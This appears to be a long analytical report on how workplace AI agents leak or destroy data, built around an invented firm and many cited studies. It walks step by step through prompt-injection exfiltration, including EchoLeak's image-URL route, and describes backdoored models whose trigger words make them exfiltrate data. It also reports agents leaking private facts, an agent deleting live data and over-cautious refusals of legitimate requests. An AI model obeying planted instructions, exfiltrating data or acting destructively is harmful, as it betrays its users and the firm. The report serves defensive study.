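If the user's own permissions don't also limit what the agent can retrieve, Leo gets the invoices. Limiting the agent to the task does not stop him, because he sets the task. Microsoft's *Agent autonomous app OAuth flow* describes how an agent can obtain a token in its own name, with no user involved. This suits a nightly job that nobody requests, but it is risky for an agent that answers questions from anyone in the firm. Such an agent needs another way to check what each person may see.

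The task term is the hardest to enforce. Dev cannot list the 40 invoices in advance, and the agent may have to open some files to find the others. Letting the model decide what the task needs would defeat the purpose, because a planted instruction could change its answer. A rough limit is more realistic. If last quarter's invoices are in a folder of 400 files, restricting the agent to that folder still gives it ten times as many files as it needs, but stops it from opening 2,600 others.

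Even the full rule covers only what an agent may open. *AgentCrypt* (Karthikeyan, Guo and colleagues, 2025) points out that "on behalf of" checks apply when an agent fetches data and do not control what it does with the data afterwards. A result can also reveal information from a file that the reader never sees. In the paper's example, Alice is allowed to see her own salary and Bob's, but not Charlie's. She asks the agent for her own salary if Charlie earns more than $100,000, and for Bob's otherwise. She is allowed to see either figure, but which one she receives can tell her whether Charlie earns more than $100,000.

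Karthikeyan and colleagues would therefore show a result only to people who are allowed to see all the data behind it. They concede that this can be too strict, because an analyst without access to every company's accounts could not see an industry average. So they allow exceptions for calculations that someone has approved in advance.

### Permissions that nobody noticed

The effective-rights rule assumes that the user's rights are correct, but in an old document store some of them probably are not. Suppose a director at Tarn once shared a folder of redundancy plans with the whole firm so that one colleague could open it from home, and then forgot about it. Ruth has been able to read those plans ever since, but she never has, because she does not know the folder exists. Her login opens 50,000 files, and looking through them at a minute each would take her about 104 eight-hour days.

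Ruth's agent can find the folder without being given its location. If she asks it to prepare for a meeting about next year's sales territories, a search for "sales team" and "next year" could return the redundancy plans among the best matches. The agent would have used only access that Ruth had. Even the task term may not prevent this, since the plans are relevant to the meeting.

Ruth could have found the same folder with an ordinary search box, but she would have had to think of the search, pick the file from a list and open it, and the file's title might have made her stop and tell someone. An agent can run several searches for one request and copy whatever it finds into its context window, so a sentence from the plans could end up in her meeting notes without her knowing where it came from.

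An agent's own permissions can also grow without anyone noticing. In July 2026, Microsoft described a common pattern in which a team gives an agent broad read access because it is quick to set up, later adds broad write access so the agent can fix the problems it finds, and never reviews either decision. *LLM agents security duality* (2026) warns that the danger grows when an agent's permissions are broader or last longer than the task requires.

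Microsoft also warns that permissions that look harmless separately can be risky together. At Tarn, one spreadsheet might list profit margins by account number, while the customer database shows which hotel has each number. Together they would reveal how much Tarn earns from the Bellwether. An administrator who approves the two connectors separately could easily miss this. Surapani and colleagues, who reviewed 89 sources, describe limiting such combinations as one of the main unsolved problems in controlling agents.

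### Common faults in Copilot Studio agents

Microsoft's Copilot Studio lets employees build agents with little or no programming. In February 2026, Microsoft's security researchers listed ten faults they often find in such agents. The list gives no figures for how common each is, and it promotes Microsoft's tools for detecting them. It is still useful evidence, because Microsoft is describing problems with its own product. Six of the faults can expose data fairly directly.

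Some of them affect whose rights apply when someone uses the agent:

- **Sharing with the whole organisation.** People who have no need for the agent can use whatever data and tools it is connected to.
- **No sign-in.** Anyone with the link can use the agent, possibly including people outside the firm. Builders sometimes turn sign-in off for testing and leave it off. Microsoft's separate security recommendations warn that a stranger who finds such an agent can use all the access it already has.
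- **The builder's login.** The agent uses the permissions of the person who built it, whoever is asking. If a finance director builds an agent this way and shares it with the warehouse, Leo can read the director's files through it.

Microsoft says that Copilot Studio uses each user's login by default, and warns builders who change this. But it also says that certain tools use the builder's login by default, so an agent can run on the builder's login without anyone deliberately choosing this.

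Another fault is letting the model choose an email's recipients, because a planted instruction can then make it send internal data to an outsider. Microsoft recommends restricting email to approved domains or fixed recipients, which would be awkward for Ruth's agent because it has to email customers.

Builders also paste passwords and access keys into an agent's instructions or actions. Anyone who can read the agent's settings can then copy these credentials and use them without the agent. The same risk exists outside Microsoft's product. In OpenAI's workspace agents, everyone with permission to chat with an agent can also view its instructions, including any passwords in them.

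The last of the six is old access that nobody has removed. An agent that nobody has used for months may still respond to requests, and a connector may remain after the project that needed it has ended. Microsoft lists unused connections and neglected MCP tools as separate faults, but both leave an unmonitored route to data. Switching an agent off does not remove its permissions. According to Microsoft's security recommendations, they all take effect again without fresh approval if someone switches it back on.

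Microsoft illustrates the list of ten faults with an invented help-desk agent. A member of the support team connects it to a company database through an MCP tool so it can give better answers, then turns off sign-in because only colleagues are supposed to use it. Microsoft says this agent has more than half of the faults, though its description makes only a few explicit. It adds that security teams rarely get an alert when someone creates an agent like this.

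## How agents disclose or destroy data without an attacker

Access controls determine which files an agent may open, but not who it may share their contents with. Ruth's agent is allowed to read the price spreadsheet and send email, so it can pass every permission check and still include another hotel's discount in its message to the Bellwether, with no attacker involved.

### Contextual integrity

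The usual way to describe this kind of mistake is with contextual integrity, a theory of privacy that Helen Nissenbaum set out in 2004. Under this theory, no information is private or public in itself, and a flow of information is appropriate if it fits the norms of the setting in which people first shared the information. *CI-Work* (Fu, Qin et al., 2026) lists five things that describe a flow: the sender, the recipient, the data subject (whoever the information is about), the type of data, and the terms on which somebody shared it, which Nissenbaum calls the transmission principle.

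In the bad email, the sender is Tarn, the recipient is the Bellwether, the data subject is a rival hotel and the data type is a discount. The rival agreed its price with Tarn on the understanding that other customers would not hear of it. Sending the same data to Tarn's accounts office would be proper. An access check can't distinguish between these cases, because it only establishes whether Ruth's agent may open the spreadsheet.

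In a comment on Schneier's *LLMs and Contextual Integrity* (2026), a reader imagines asking an assistant to announce a new job and finding the salary in the announcement. That case is easy to judge, but sharing pay information is harder to judge when a colleague has some reason to know about it. Suppose Ruth ran Tarn's stand at a trade fair, and Dev in accounts asks his agent to send her a summary of the fair's costs. Leo spent ten days building the stand. The agent takes Leo's salary of $52,000 from the payroll, divides it by 260 working days and writes "Leo, ten days: $2,000". The summary doesn't state Leo's salary, but Ruth can easily calculate it from that line.

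Here the sender, recipient, subject and type of data are all clear, so any dispute is about the terms on which the data is shared. Tarn keeps a record of Leo's salary to pay him and do its accounts, and costing a project is arguably part of accounting. But Ruth is not Leo's manager, and he might well object to her knowing what he earns. Whether she should see his salary depends on Tarn's customs, which may be unwritten. Contextual integrity helps locate the disagreement but doesn't settle it. Combining the cost of everyone's time into a single figure would be a sensible compromise, unless Leo and Ruth were the only people on the stand, because she could then subtract her own pay to work out his.

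People also disagree about such cases. *PiSAs* (Gupta, Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues, 2026) presents a test of privacy among colleagues who share a system of agents. People asked to check the test's labels agreed with them on whether a fact was appropriate for a task in 86.5% of cases, and on who should be able to see it in 80.6%. A leak rate of a few per cent on a test like this may therefore mean very little, though most of the rates researchers report are much higher.

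### Measured leak rates

*AgentDAM* (Zharmagambetov, Pavlova and colleagues, 2025) gave agents 246 tasks on working copies of a shopping site, Reddit and GitLab, where programmers share code. Each task came with a chat, email thread or note containing both the information the agent needed and something private that it didn't. One agent was asked to approve a colleague's code with a short comment. It did, but the comment also mentioned that someone called Rachel would soon be away.

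GPT-4o mini leaked data in 46% of tasks, GPT-4o in 36% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 10%. Leaks were most common in tasks that called for a lot of writing. At least one model leaked data in 89 of the 96 tasks that involved writing a Reddit post, but in only 1 of the 26 that involved adding a product to a wish list.

Zharmagambetov and colleagues also conclude that models judge privacy much better when asked about it than when they act. This finding is less certain than it looks, because the scores for acting in that comparison are identical to the task-success scores in the main results. The researchers seem to have used the wrong column. With the privacy scores from the main results, the gap remains for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, nearly disappears for GPT-4 Turbo and reverses for the two Llama models.

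Agents can also disclose data by answering questions from people who aren't entitled to the answers. In *CRMArena-Pro*, Huang, Prabhakar and colleagues (2025) connected agents to a realistic but synthetic customer database from Salesforce, then asked for other customers' contact details, internal sales figures and confidential company rules. The agents should have refused, but none of the nine models did so more than 2.9% of the time under standard instructions. The study counted refusals rather than disclosures, so it doesn't show how often the agents handed over the data. The same agents completed only 7% to 39% of ordinary customer-facing tasks in single exchanges, so many of them probably failed to find the requested data.

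Newer models do better at their work but still leak sensitive data. *PrivacyFlow* (Staab, Wollschläger et al., 2026) tested six models on 986 sequences of about six tasks each, in a simulated mailbox, calendar and notebook where new messages kept arriving. The test specified who was allowed to know each sensitive fact. Gemini 3.8 Flash leaked least often, in 10.5% of tasks, and Kimi K2 most often, in 31.9%. Gemini got through 52.9% of whole sequences without a leak, and Kimi through 13.0%. If each task carried an independent 10.5% risk of a leak, an agent would have a 51% chance of getting through six tasks without one, which is close to Gemini's result.

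Between 86% and 92% of the leaks occurred in tasks that the agent completed successfully, so a user who checks only whether the task was done would miss most of them. But the researchers set traps, such as putting private facts in items the agent had to forward, so these rates are probably higher than an ordinary office would see.

### Too much in the context window

Agents often retrieve more information than a task needs, and they can leak the excess. Fu and colleagues, most of whom work at Microsoft, tested nine models in 125 simulated office tasks. In each task, the agent could retrieve four facts the recipient needed and four the recipient should not get. The share of cases with at least one leak ranged from 15.8% for DeepSeek-R1 to 50.9% for Grok-3.

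The researchers then varied the number of facts of each kind given to GPT-5, from one to twelve. As the number grew, each sensitive fact became less likely to leak, but the chance that at least one would leak rose steadily. Busy people often tell an agent to be thorough, or list sources for it to use without first checking them for anything sensitive. The first instruction also made leaks more common, and the second nearly doubled the leak rate.

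Whether an agent discloses surplus data also depends on the kind of data. Gupta and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol almost never used personal facts that had nothing to do with the task (0.2%). But it passed on 35.7% of private details attached to a useful fact, such as the medical appointment that explains why someone is busy at ten o'clock, and 42.9% of facts that seemed relevant to a decision but should not have affected it. At Tarn, an agent preparing notes on sales territories is therefore unlikely to mention a colleague's divorce, but might well mention the redundancy plans.

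Data can also escape in a tool call, before the agent writes to anyone. *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026) tested this in 120 sessions where the agent held a profile with four protected fields. In 60 of the sessions, the agent copied protected fields into a tool call, with an average of 3.25 fields copied in each of those 60. If the tool belongs to an outside company, that company now has the data.

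*AskWearables* (2026) provides the best evidence that the problem may be shrinking. It tested agents that handle data from fitness trackers, some of which had to draft a message to the user's manager. Agents with all the raw data in context leaked in 55.0% of runs, and agents that fetched data with tools leaked in 23.7%. With a gate that released only permitted figures, the rate was 0.3%. Models that anyone can download accounted for nearly all the leaks. The three leading commercial models in the test leaked in at most 1 of 20 runs under any condition. With only 20 runs, though, a model that leaked 10% of the time would still have about a 39% chance of leaking no more than once. Sleep figures and heart rates are also easier to recognise as private than a remark buried in an email.

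### Memory carried between tasks and people

A model with memory can disclose a fact outside the conversation where it was harmless. *CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025) tested models with about 147 remembered facts on each of ten invented people, asking them to write messages for these people to landlords, banks, employers and others. One message to a landlord disclosed that a nursing board had suspended the tenant's licence. A message to a company's benefits office included the case number of an employee's divorce.

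The researchers scored only facts that their labelling model classified the same way under three different attitudes to privacy, which excluded disputed cases like Leo's pay. They ran each task five times and counted a fact as leaked if it appeared even once in a message where it didn't belong. By this measure, GPT-4o leaked 14.8% of the facts and Qwen-3 32B leaked 69.1%.

A measure like this rises with use, because every new message is another chance to leak. GPT-5 had leaked 0.1% of the facts after one task and 9.6% after 40. With five attempts at each task, the figure reached 25.1%. If a fact has probability *p* of appearing in any one message, and the messages are independent, the chance that it appears at least once in *n* messages is:

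**1 − (1 − p)ⁿ**

Ruth's agent has a note in memory that the Bellwether renewed at an 8% discount. If each email to another hotel has a 1% chance of including that note, the chance that at least one of 40 emails includes it is about 33%. Ruth could check the first ten carefully, find nothing wrong and reasonably stop checking.

Commercial products have the same weakness. *FORGETMENOT* (2026) describes a small demonstration in which Google's Gemini sent emails to third parties. Gemini disclosed 71% of the remembered personal details at least once, although the conversations that led to the emails had not mentioned them. The details included a home address, an immigration status and a miscarriage. Gemini disclosed only 10% of identifiers.

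When several people's agents share a memory, a fact can also reach the wrong colleague without anyone sending a message. When Gupta and colleagues gave each agent a private store and access to a common one, the agents found 14 to 25 percentage points more of the facts they needed. But the share of restricted facts that reached an unauthorised colleague's agent, through messages or memory, rose from 15–28% to 36–50%, depending on how strongly the instructions stressed privacy. At Tarn, the personnel manager's agent might save a note in the shared memory that Leo is off sick with depression, and Ruth's agent might find it when she asks who can help at the next trade fair.

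### A wider audience than the sources had

An agent's answer may be appropriate for one reader but not for everyone in a group. If an agent has access to five private facts and posts in a channel with 20 members, there are 100 combinations of fact and reader, and revealing one fact to the wrong person is a leak. *MuPPET* (Ruzzetti, Emde and colleagues, 2026) tested this risk in simulated workplace chats. The assistant spoke for one employee and had notes from that employee's earlier private conversations. A colleague then asked it an ordinary question, such as one about scheduling.

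GPT-5.5 leaked information in 14% of cases when only the questioner would see the reply, and in 27% when the whole group would. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate rose from 10% to 23%. The small Llama 3.1 8B was the only one of the seven models to leak less in a group, and the difference was slight. In both settings, the instructions specified who should not receive the information, so the models had less to work out than they would in a real office.

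An agent can more easily overlook who will read its output when it isn't writing an ordinary message. Staab and colleagues ran a pilot study with OpenClaw, an agent that people can install themselves. In one task, it had to schedule a meeting to dismiss an employee. It chose the right person for the meeting, but also told them that the company had been investigating them covertly and planned to cut off their login.

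Agents seem to leak information more often to colleagues than to outsiders. In Fu and colleagues' tests, GPT-5 leaked information in 17% of messages to people outside the company, but in 36% of messages to the sender's superiors. Oversharing with a manager may do less damage than oversharing with a competitor, but it is still serious if the information includes someone's medical history.

### Passwords and access keys

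Programmers often keep passwords and access keys in the same folders as their code. A coding agent that reads a whole folder to find a bug copies those secrets into its context window and sends them to the model's provider. It may then paste them into a public bug report, along with the other settings needed to reproduce the bug.

Evidence on how often this happens is mostly indirect. In AgentDAM, at least one model leaked private data in 14 of the 16 tasks that involved opening a new GitLab issue, but the results do not separate access keys from other private data, such as religion and illness. In the pilot by Staab and colleagues, OpenClaw disclosed internal passwords, but the total of 87 privacy failures in 240 steps covers failures of all kinds.

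*CredLeakBench* (2026) directly measures how often agents leak credentials, though its tests include fraudulent messages as well as honest mistakes. Claude Opus 4.8 leaked credentials in 31.2% of cases when told to log in somewhere, and in 1.8% when it had to decide for itself. But it also refused 88.3% of legitimate requests when deciding for itself, up from 6.6%, which would make it of little use to a programmer.

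### Discretion and task success

Most of these studies found some version of a trade-off between protecting sensitive data and conveying what recipients need. In Fu and colleagues' tests, DeepSeek-R1 leaked least but conveyed only 53% of what recipients needed, while Grok-3 leaked most and conveyed 95%. Asking GPT-5 to withhold sensitive information reduced the share of cases with a leak from 28% to 21%, but also reduced the share of needed facts it conveyed from 93% to 81%.

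Gupta and colleagues got similar results with much newer models, all given strict privacy instructions. They compared a single agent that held the whole team's data with a system in which each person had their own agent and the agents had to ask one another for facts. The table shows how many inappropriate facts the agents used or passed on in at least one of three runs, and how often they got the task right.

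| Model | Single agent: inappropriate facts used | Single agent: tasks correct | Agent per person: inappropriate facts used | Agent per person: tasks correct |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 40.3% | 83.3% | 11.4% | 71.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 39.1% | 70.4% | 10.4% | 58.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 19.3% | 76.3% | 11.9% | 41.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 36.5% | 78.5% | 19.7% | 57.8% |

These figures include facts that an agent put in its working summary, so not all of those facts would have reached a reader. Dividing up the data still made every model disclose less and complete fewer tasks correctly. GPT-6 Astra's success rate fell the most, to 42%.

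The trade-off between protecting data and completing tasks is probably not inevitable, because Gupta and colleagues and Staab and colleagues designed their tasks so that an agent could complete each one without leaking. Staab and colleagues also had models plan what to share, and with whom, before acting. For Gemini 3.8 Flash, this prevented 382 leaks and caused 57 new ones. It also caused 240 new task failures, but only 26 of those were in tasks where planning had prevented a leak. Most of the rest were incomplete actions, such as an email that left out a necessary detail. The new failures therefore came mainly from poor planning rather than from withholding sensitive data. Tasks also took almost four times as long with planning.

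A simple instruction to protect privacy was cheaper but much less effective. It changed the share of tasks without a leak by at most 3.2 percentage points, and Gemini 3.8 Flash leaked more often with it. Mireshghallah and colleagues found that such instructions tend to make a model share less of everything, including what the recipient needs. Training may work better. Schneier quotes the summary of a study in which training models on only 700 examples substantially reduced improper disclosure without hurting performance.

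### Agents that staff install themselves

An over-cautious agent can create a different risk, because staff who find it useless may install another. Suppose Dev gets tired of refusals from Tarn's approved agent. He downloads one a friend recommends, connects it to his work mail and documents, and pays for the model with his own credit card. He means no harm and may well get more done.

The new agent can open the same 12,000 files as Dev, whereas Tarn restricted the approved agent to finance folders. The new agent sends whatever it retrieves to a supplier with which Tarn has no contract, and it may call the supplier's model hundreds of times a day. Tarn doesn't know which company has the text, who can read it there or when the company will delete it. If the supplier uses customers' text for training, Tarn has had no chance to object.

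Under contextual integrity, this can be improper even if nobody at the supplier looks at the data. A hotel gave Tarn its bank details on certain terms, which probably didn't include passing the details to a company Tarn has never heard of. Whether this also counts as data loss depends on what the supplier does with the data, which Tarn can't check.

Dev's agent may also have a memory, stored on his laptop or in his personal account. When he leaves Tarn and his login is closed, the agent could still have months of notes about the firm's customers. Banning unapproved agents would give Tarn grounds to discipline him, but it wouldn't retrieve the notes or fix the refusals that made him look for another agent.

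### Meta and Replit

An incident at Meta in March 2026 shows that an agent can cause a disclosure through the advice it gives. *Meta AI agent exposes sensitive data in internal leak* (Knowles, 2026) reports that Meta confirmed an internal agent gave an engineer faulty guidance in response to a routine query. The steps it proposed made a large volume of company and user data visible to employees who would not normally have had access. The exposure lasted about two hours, and Meta classed it as "Sev-1", a label for serious incidents.

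Accounts differ on what the agent did. ComplexDiscovery's *When the Agent Goes Off Script* reports that the agent should have replied privately to the engineer but posted its answer on an internal forum, and that the post exposed the data. The AI Incident Database records that an employee followed the agent's advice, which fits Meta's confirmation better. Both may be partly right, since the agent could have posted in the wrong place before somebody acted on the post. ComplexDiscovery adds that Meta found no evidence that anyone exploited the exposure and said no user data was mishandled externally, but has not published a detailed account.

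If an employee did carry out the steps, tighter limits on the agent's access would not have prevented the exposure, because the employee made the change using their own permissions. The most alarming entry in a log of the agent's actions might have been a forum post.

In the July 2025 Replit case that Proofpoint cites, a coding agent allegedly deleted live data, meaning records that a business is using rather than a copy for testing. Contextual integrity doesn't apply here because a deletion sends nothing to anyone, and the leak tests above don't measure destruction either.

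A reasonable request could cause a similar accident at Tarn. Ruth asks her agent to remove duplicate entries from the customer database, and it treats hotels with the same name as duplicates, even when they are in different cities. If it wrongly deletes 1% of the 12,000 records, Tarn loses 120 customers' details. Restoring last night's backup would recover them but erase whatever staff had entered since. Merging the records would be worse than deleting them, because a record that gives one hotel another hotel's discount looks like any other. By the time somebody noticed, the mistake might be in every backup Tarn had kept.

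## How outsiders and dishonest staff take data through agents

People also take data through agents deliberately. An outsider can plant instructions in something Ruth's agent reads, offer Tarn a model with a hidden fault, or steal the credentials that connect the agent to Tarn's systems. A dishonest employee can simply ask the agent for the data.

### Why a model cannot keep instructions and data apart

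Most software separates instructions from data. If a hotel registered with Tarn as "Delete All Records", a well-written program would store the name and delete nothing, because the programmer fixed in advance which part of each request is the command. Badly written programs paste what a visitor types into the command itself, which allows an attack called SQL injection. The programmer Simon Willison recalls in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025) that he named prompt injection after this attack.

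SQL injection can be reliably prevented by sending the command and the data separately. Language models have no equivalent defence, because Ruth's request and a stranger's email reach the model as one sequence of text. Software can check that a date is a date, but Reddy and Gujral (2025) point out in *EchoLeak* that nobody can check free-form language so strictly. Ruth also wouldn't want a model that ignored every request in her mail. If the Bellwether writes "please send the quote to our new address", she probably wants the agent to do it.

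The software around the model labels text as coming from the user or from a tool, and developers train models to give the user's words more authority. Models learn to respond to these labels, but nothing forces them to. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) calls such labels useful but says they do not create a hard security boundary.

Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, studied how the labels affect the internal activity of several models. They trained a simple classifier to identify a text's label from that activity, using identical text under every label so that the classifier could learn only the label's effect. They then took text written in the style of a user and labelled it as a tool's output. In three of the models, the classifier still gave a probability of 79% to 88% that the text came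 from the user, so the text's style had outweighed its label.

This confusion also predicted how often attacks stole data. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent send out data, the attacks that the classifier scored as least confusing to the model succeeded 2% of the time, and those it scored as most confusing succeeded 70% of the time. In a separate test, an agent with access to a file of secrets had to summarise a web page. Ordinary planted commands succeeded at most 2% of the time on every model but one. When the researchers added text that imitated the model's own reasoning, the rate rose to between 56% and 70%. The style of the added text seems to have caused much of this increase, because rewording it without changing its argument reduced its success rate from 61% to 10%.

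Ye and colleagues distinguish two reasons why a model might resist an attack. It may detect that the text came from a tool, in which case rewording the attack should make no difference. Or it may match the text to attacks from its training, and then a reworded attack may well succeed. They think current defences rely mostly on matching, which would explain why some models score almost perfectly on standard tests but fail against determined human attackers. The models they attacked date from 2025 or earlier, so the percentages are out of date, but later models still receive all their input as one sequence.

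### Willison's three conditions

A planted instruction does not cost Tarn any data unless the agent can reach something valuable and get it to the attacker. Willison therefore names three conditions for this kind of theft, which he calls the "lethal trifecta":

- The agent has access to private data.
- The agent takes in untrusted content, meaning text or images that an attacker could control.
- The agent has some way to communicate with the outside world.

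All three have to hold, so removing any one of them blocks the theft. The difficulty is what else goes with it.

| Tarn removes | Why the theft fails | What Ruth loses |
|---|---|---|
| Access to private data | The agent has nothing worth taking | Answers about prices, contracts and orders |
| Untrusted content | The attacker's words never reach the model | Help with customers' emails and attachments |
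| Every way out | The data stays inside Tarn | Replies that the agent sends by itself |

Useful office agents tend to meet all three conditions because ordinary office tasks require them. To answer a hotel's question about a late delivery, Ruth's agent has to read the hotel's email, look up the order and send a reply. Willison observes that a single email tool can be enough, since a mailbox holds private messages and accepts new ones from anybody. He also worries that MCP encourages people to combine connectors from different suppliers. No supplier controls the combination, even if each can secure its own product.

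Untrusted content is easy to underestimate because it can sit in a company's own records. Willison's *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, a running collection of cases, describes a flaw that researchers found in Salesforce's agents in 2025. The attacker's text came in through a website form for sales enquiries and stayed in the company's customer database until an employee asked the agent about that enquiry. Strangers may also have written parts of Tarn's customer database, which Tarn might reasonably think of as its own data.

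The routes by which data leaves are even easier to miss. In the Salesforce case, the agent's answer included an image from a website that Salesforce had approved. The researchers had bought the website's address after its registration lapsed, so they received the data when the image loaded. In May 2026, Willison described a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot Cowork that let an agent email its own user without approval. The email could contain images that sent data elsewhere when the user opened it, even though the message itself never left the user's inbox.

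The three conditions also don't have to hold at the same time. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* warns that a planted document can alter an agent's long-term memory and influence an unrelated session weeks later. If Ruth's agent reads a stranger's web page on Monday and saves a note from it, the agent may follow the stranger's instructions on Friday, even if it opens only internal files that day.

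An agent that can't be used to steal data can still be unsafe in other ways. In June 2026, OpenAI began offering ordinary ChatGPT users a "Lockdown Mode" that limits outgoing requests. OpenAI warns that planted text can still reach the model and make its answers wrong. At Tarn, an agent that cannot send data out could still delete customer records by following instructions in an email.

### EchoLeak

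EchoLeak shows how all three conditions can hold for an assistant that seems to have no way of sending anything. It was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions using their mail, files and chats. Researchers at Aim Labs, part of a company that sold AI security products, found it and reported it to Microsoft. People outside a firm could not use its Copilot, and Copilot could not send email on its own. The theft nevertheless needed only one email from an outsider:

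1. The outsider wrote instructions in the email as if they were for the employee. Microsoft had a filter for prompt injection, but it did not flag the message.
2. The employee later asked Copilot a work question. Copilot searched for relevant material and put the email in its context window alongside internal documents.
3. The model followed the email's instructions. It chose sensitive information from the context window and included it in the web address of an image in its answer. Microsoft's software normally removed outside links, but a gap let this one through.
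4. The employee's screen loaded the image automatically. It was supposed to load images only from approved sites, but one of those was a Microsoft service that fetched material from other sites on request. The data went out as part of the address.

The email also told Copilot not to mention it, so the employee would have seen at most a broken image.

Copilot opened only data that the employee was allowed to open, so the permission checks did not stop it. In *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, Ravia (2025), who works for the group that found the flaw, calls this a "scope violation", meaning that an email from outside the firm had directed the model to data from inside it. Anything in the context window could have leaked, including earlier parts of the conversation. But the theft would have failed if any one of Microsoft's safeguards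 had worked. The last two steps of the attack depended on faults in ordinary software that Microsoft could repair without making the model any better at telling instructions from data.

Aim Labs had a working demonstration of EchoLeak in January 2025. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May, and both companies made it public on 11 June. The demonstration showed that such a theft was possible, but Microsoft said the flaw had affected no customers.

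EchoLeak is called "zero-click" because the employee did not have to click a link or open the email, but they did have to ask Copilot something that led it to retrieve the message. Willison lists more than a dozen earlier demonstrations against AI products, beginning with ChatGPT in April 2023, although Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of prompt injection taking data from a working AI product. Ravia makes a narrower claim that is easier to defend, which is that the earlier attacks needed the user to point the assistant at a malicious page or file, or could take only certain data.

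Willison says suppliers fixed nearly all of those earlier flaws promptly, usually by blocking the route the data took out. That fixes the individual flaw, but in the Copilot Cowork case, a year after EchoLeak, data again left a Microsoft product through an image.

### What a planted request can obtain

An attacker who gets instructions to the model may still not get all the data they want. *Simple Prompt Injection Attacks Can Leak Personal Data Observed by LLM Agents* (Alizadeh, Samei and colleagues, 2025) tested this on six models, using a fictional banking agent from AgentDojo, a standard set of tests for attacks on agents. While carrying out one of 16 ordinary tasks, such as paying a bill, the agent read a planted message with instructions to email some of the customer's details to a stranger. The researchers varied which details the agent was told to send.

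| Details requested | What happened |
|---|---|
| Balance and address | Succeeded in 93% of tests on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 55% on Llama 4 |
| Password only | Failed every time on every model except Llama 4 |
| Password and one other detail | GPT-3.5 Turbo gave up the password in 18.75% of tests and Llama 4 in 12.5%; the other four never did |
| Password and two other details | Four of the six models gave up the password at least once |

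Most models averaged about 20% across the four kinds of request. When the researchers added 32 tasks and tested GPT-4o on all 48, the rate was near 15% for most types of task. Requests to look up account information were among the riskiest, probably because a planted request for data looks much like the task itself.

The models evidently protected information that looked like a secret. When a message asked for a password and a balance, a model would often refuse to give the password but reveal the balance. This gives little protection to Tarn, whose most valuable information is a list of discounts. Discounts don't look like secrets because they are just numbers in a spreadsheet, and Ruth's agent sends such numbers to hotels every day.

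These results come from six models that are now old, and the scoring may overstate the attacker's success. The published code for some of the tests counts a detail as leaked if it appears anywhere in the agent's output. Several sample replies tell the customer their own balance, which is a leak only if the agent also emailed it to the stranger.

### How often attacks succeed on 2026 models

Newer models are much harder to trick, but attack success rates depend heavily on who is attacking and how many tries they get. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a large public contest in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models in 41 scenarios. An attempt succeeded if the agent did something harmful and, in almost every scenario, its final answer showed no sign of it. About 3% of attempts (8,648) succeeded. The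 success rate was lowest against Claude Opus 4.5, at 0.5%, and highest against Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 8.5%. More capable models were only slightly more resistant.

Unlike a stranger, the contestants could read the agent's conversation before writing their attack, and they knew exactly which action to aim for. Dziemian and colleagues therefore describe their success rates as an upper bound for attacks of this kind, not an estimate of how often real ones succeed. However, successes kept growing roughly in line with attempts, so the contestants were not running out of ideas. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists further rounds of the contest up to August 2026.

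OpenAI's own tests show rapid improvement. The company uses an automated attacker called GPT-Red to write planted instructions. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that these instructions succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol in 3.77% of attempts. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) puts the rate for the next model at 0.21%, an 18-fold reduction within weeks. Because OpenAI also used GPT-Red to train the model, the result is weaker evidence about kinds of attack that GPT-Red does not produce. The remaining 0.21% also matters because attackers can send many emails for almost nothing. If Tarn received 1,000 messages as effective as GPT-Red's, about two would succeed.

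Willison's collection discusses a test of coding agents that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, using 72 scenarios Anthropic had not seen. With a mode switched on that checks risky actions automatically, three Claude models (Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5) resisted all 720 attacks. This is the best result so far, but 72 scenarios is a small sample. If attackers could break 4% of all such scenarios, a sample of 72 would still have about a 5% chance of including none of the breakable ones. Willison wants more independent confirmation. He doubts that any such check could catch a software package that looks like a normal part of the job and steals the data itself once the agent runs it.

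Results for one model can also differ greatly between settings. VentureBeat reports Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attack attempts failed. When the model operated a computer through its screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the chance of at least one success reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. With extra safeguards, it reached 57.1%. If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, the chance without them would have passed 98% after 20 attempts. The attempts were therefore not independent, and in some scenarios the attacker evidently kept failing regardless of the number of attempts.

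### Models with hidden triggers

An attacker can also tamper with the model itself. Zhang and Pei (2026), in *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data*, trained three small, openly available models to behave normally until a question contained certain ordinary words from a particular field, such as medicine or video streaming. The model then looked up what the agent had stored about the user and sent it to the attacker's server in a request disguised as a web search. It also answered the question, so the user would have little reason to suspect anything.

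The triggers worked on more than 94% of test questions for every model and field. With triggers of two or more words, at most 0.3% of unrelated questions set off the behaviour. The altered models scored only about 1% lower than the originals on a standard conversation test, so a firm that tried one out before adopting it could easily miss the fault.

This attack does not need text from strangers, one of Willison's conditions, because the user's own innocent question triggers it. The model itself is untrusted, so keeping strangers' text away from it would not help, but blocking its means of sending data out would. Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, points out that a model cut off from the network cannot send data anywhere, whatever its training has hidden in it.

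The attack in the study requires the victim to download the attacker's version of a model and run it in an agent that stores personal details and can contact any website. Zhang and Pei accept that supplier-hosted agents with a strict list of permitted connections are less exposed. The most likely victim at Tarn is therefore someone like Dev, who installs an agent that a friend recommends. The researchers used invented user data and calculated how much a long conversation would reveal instead of observing real ones. They call those totals an upper bound because a real user might change the subject or refuse to answer.

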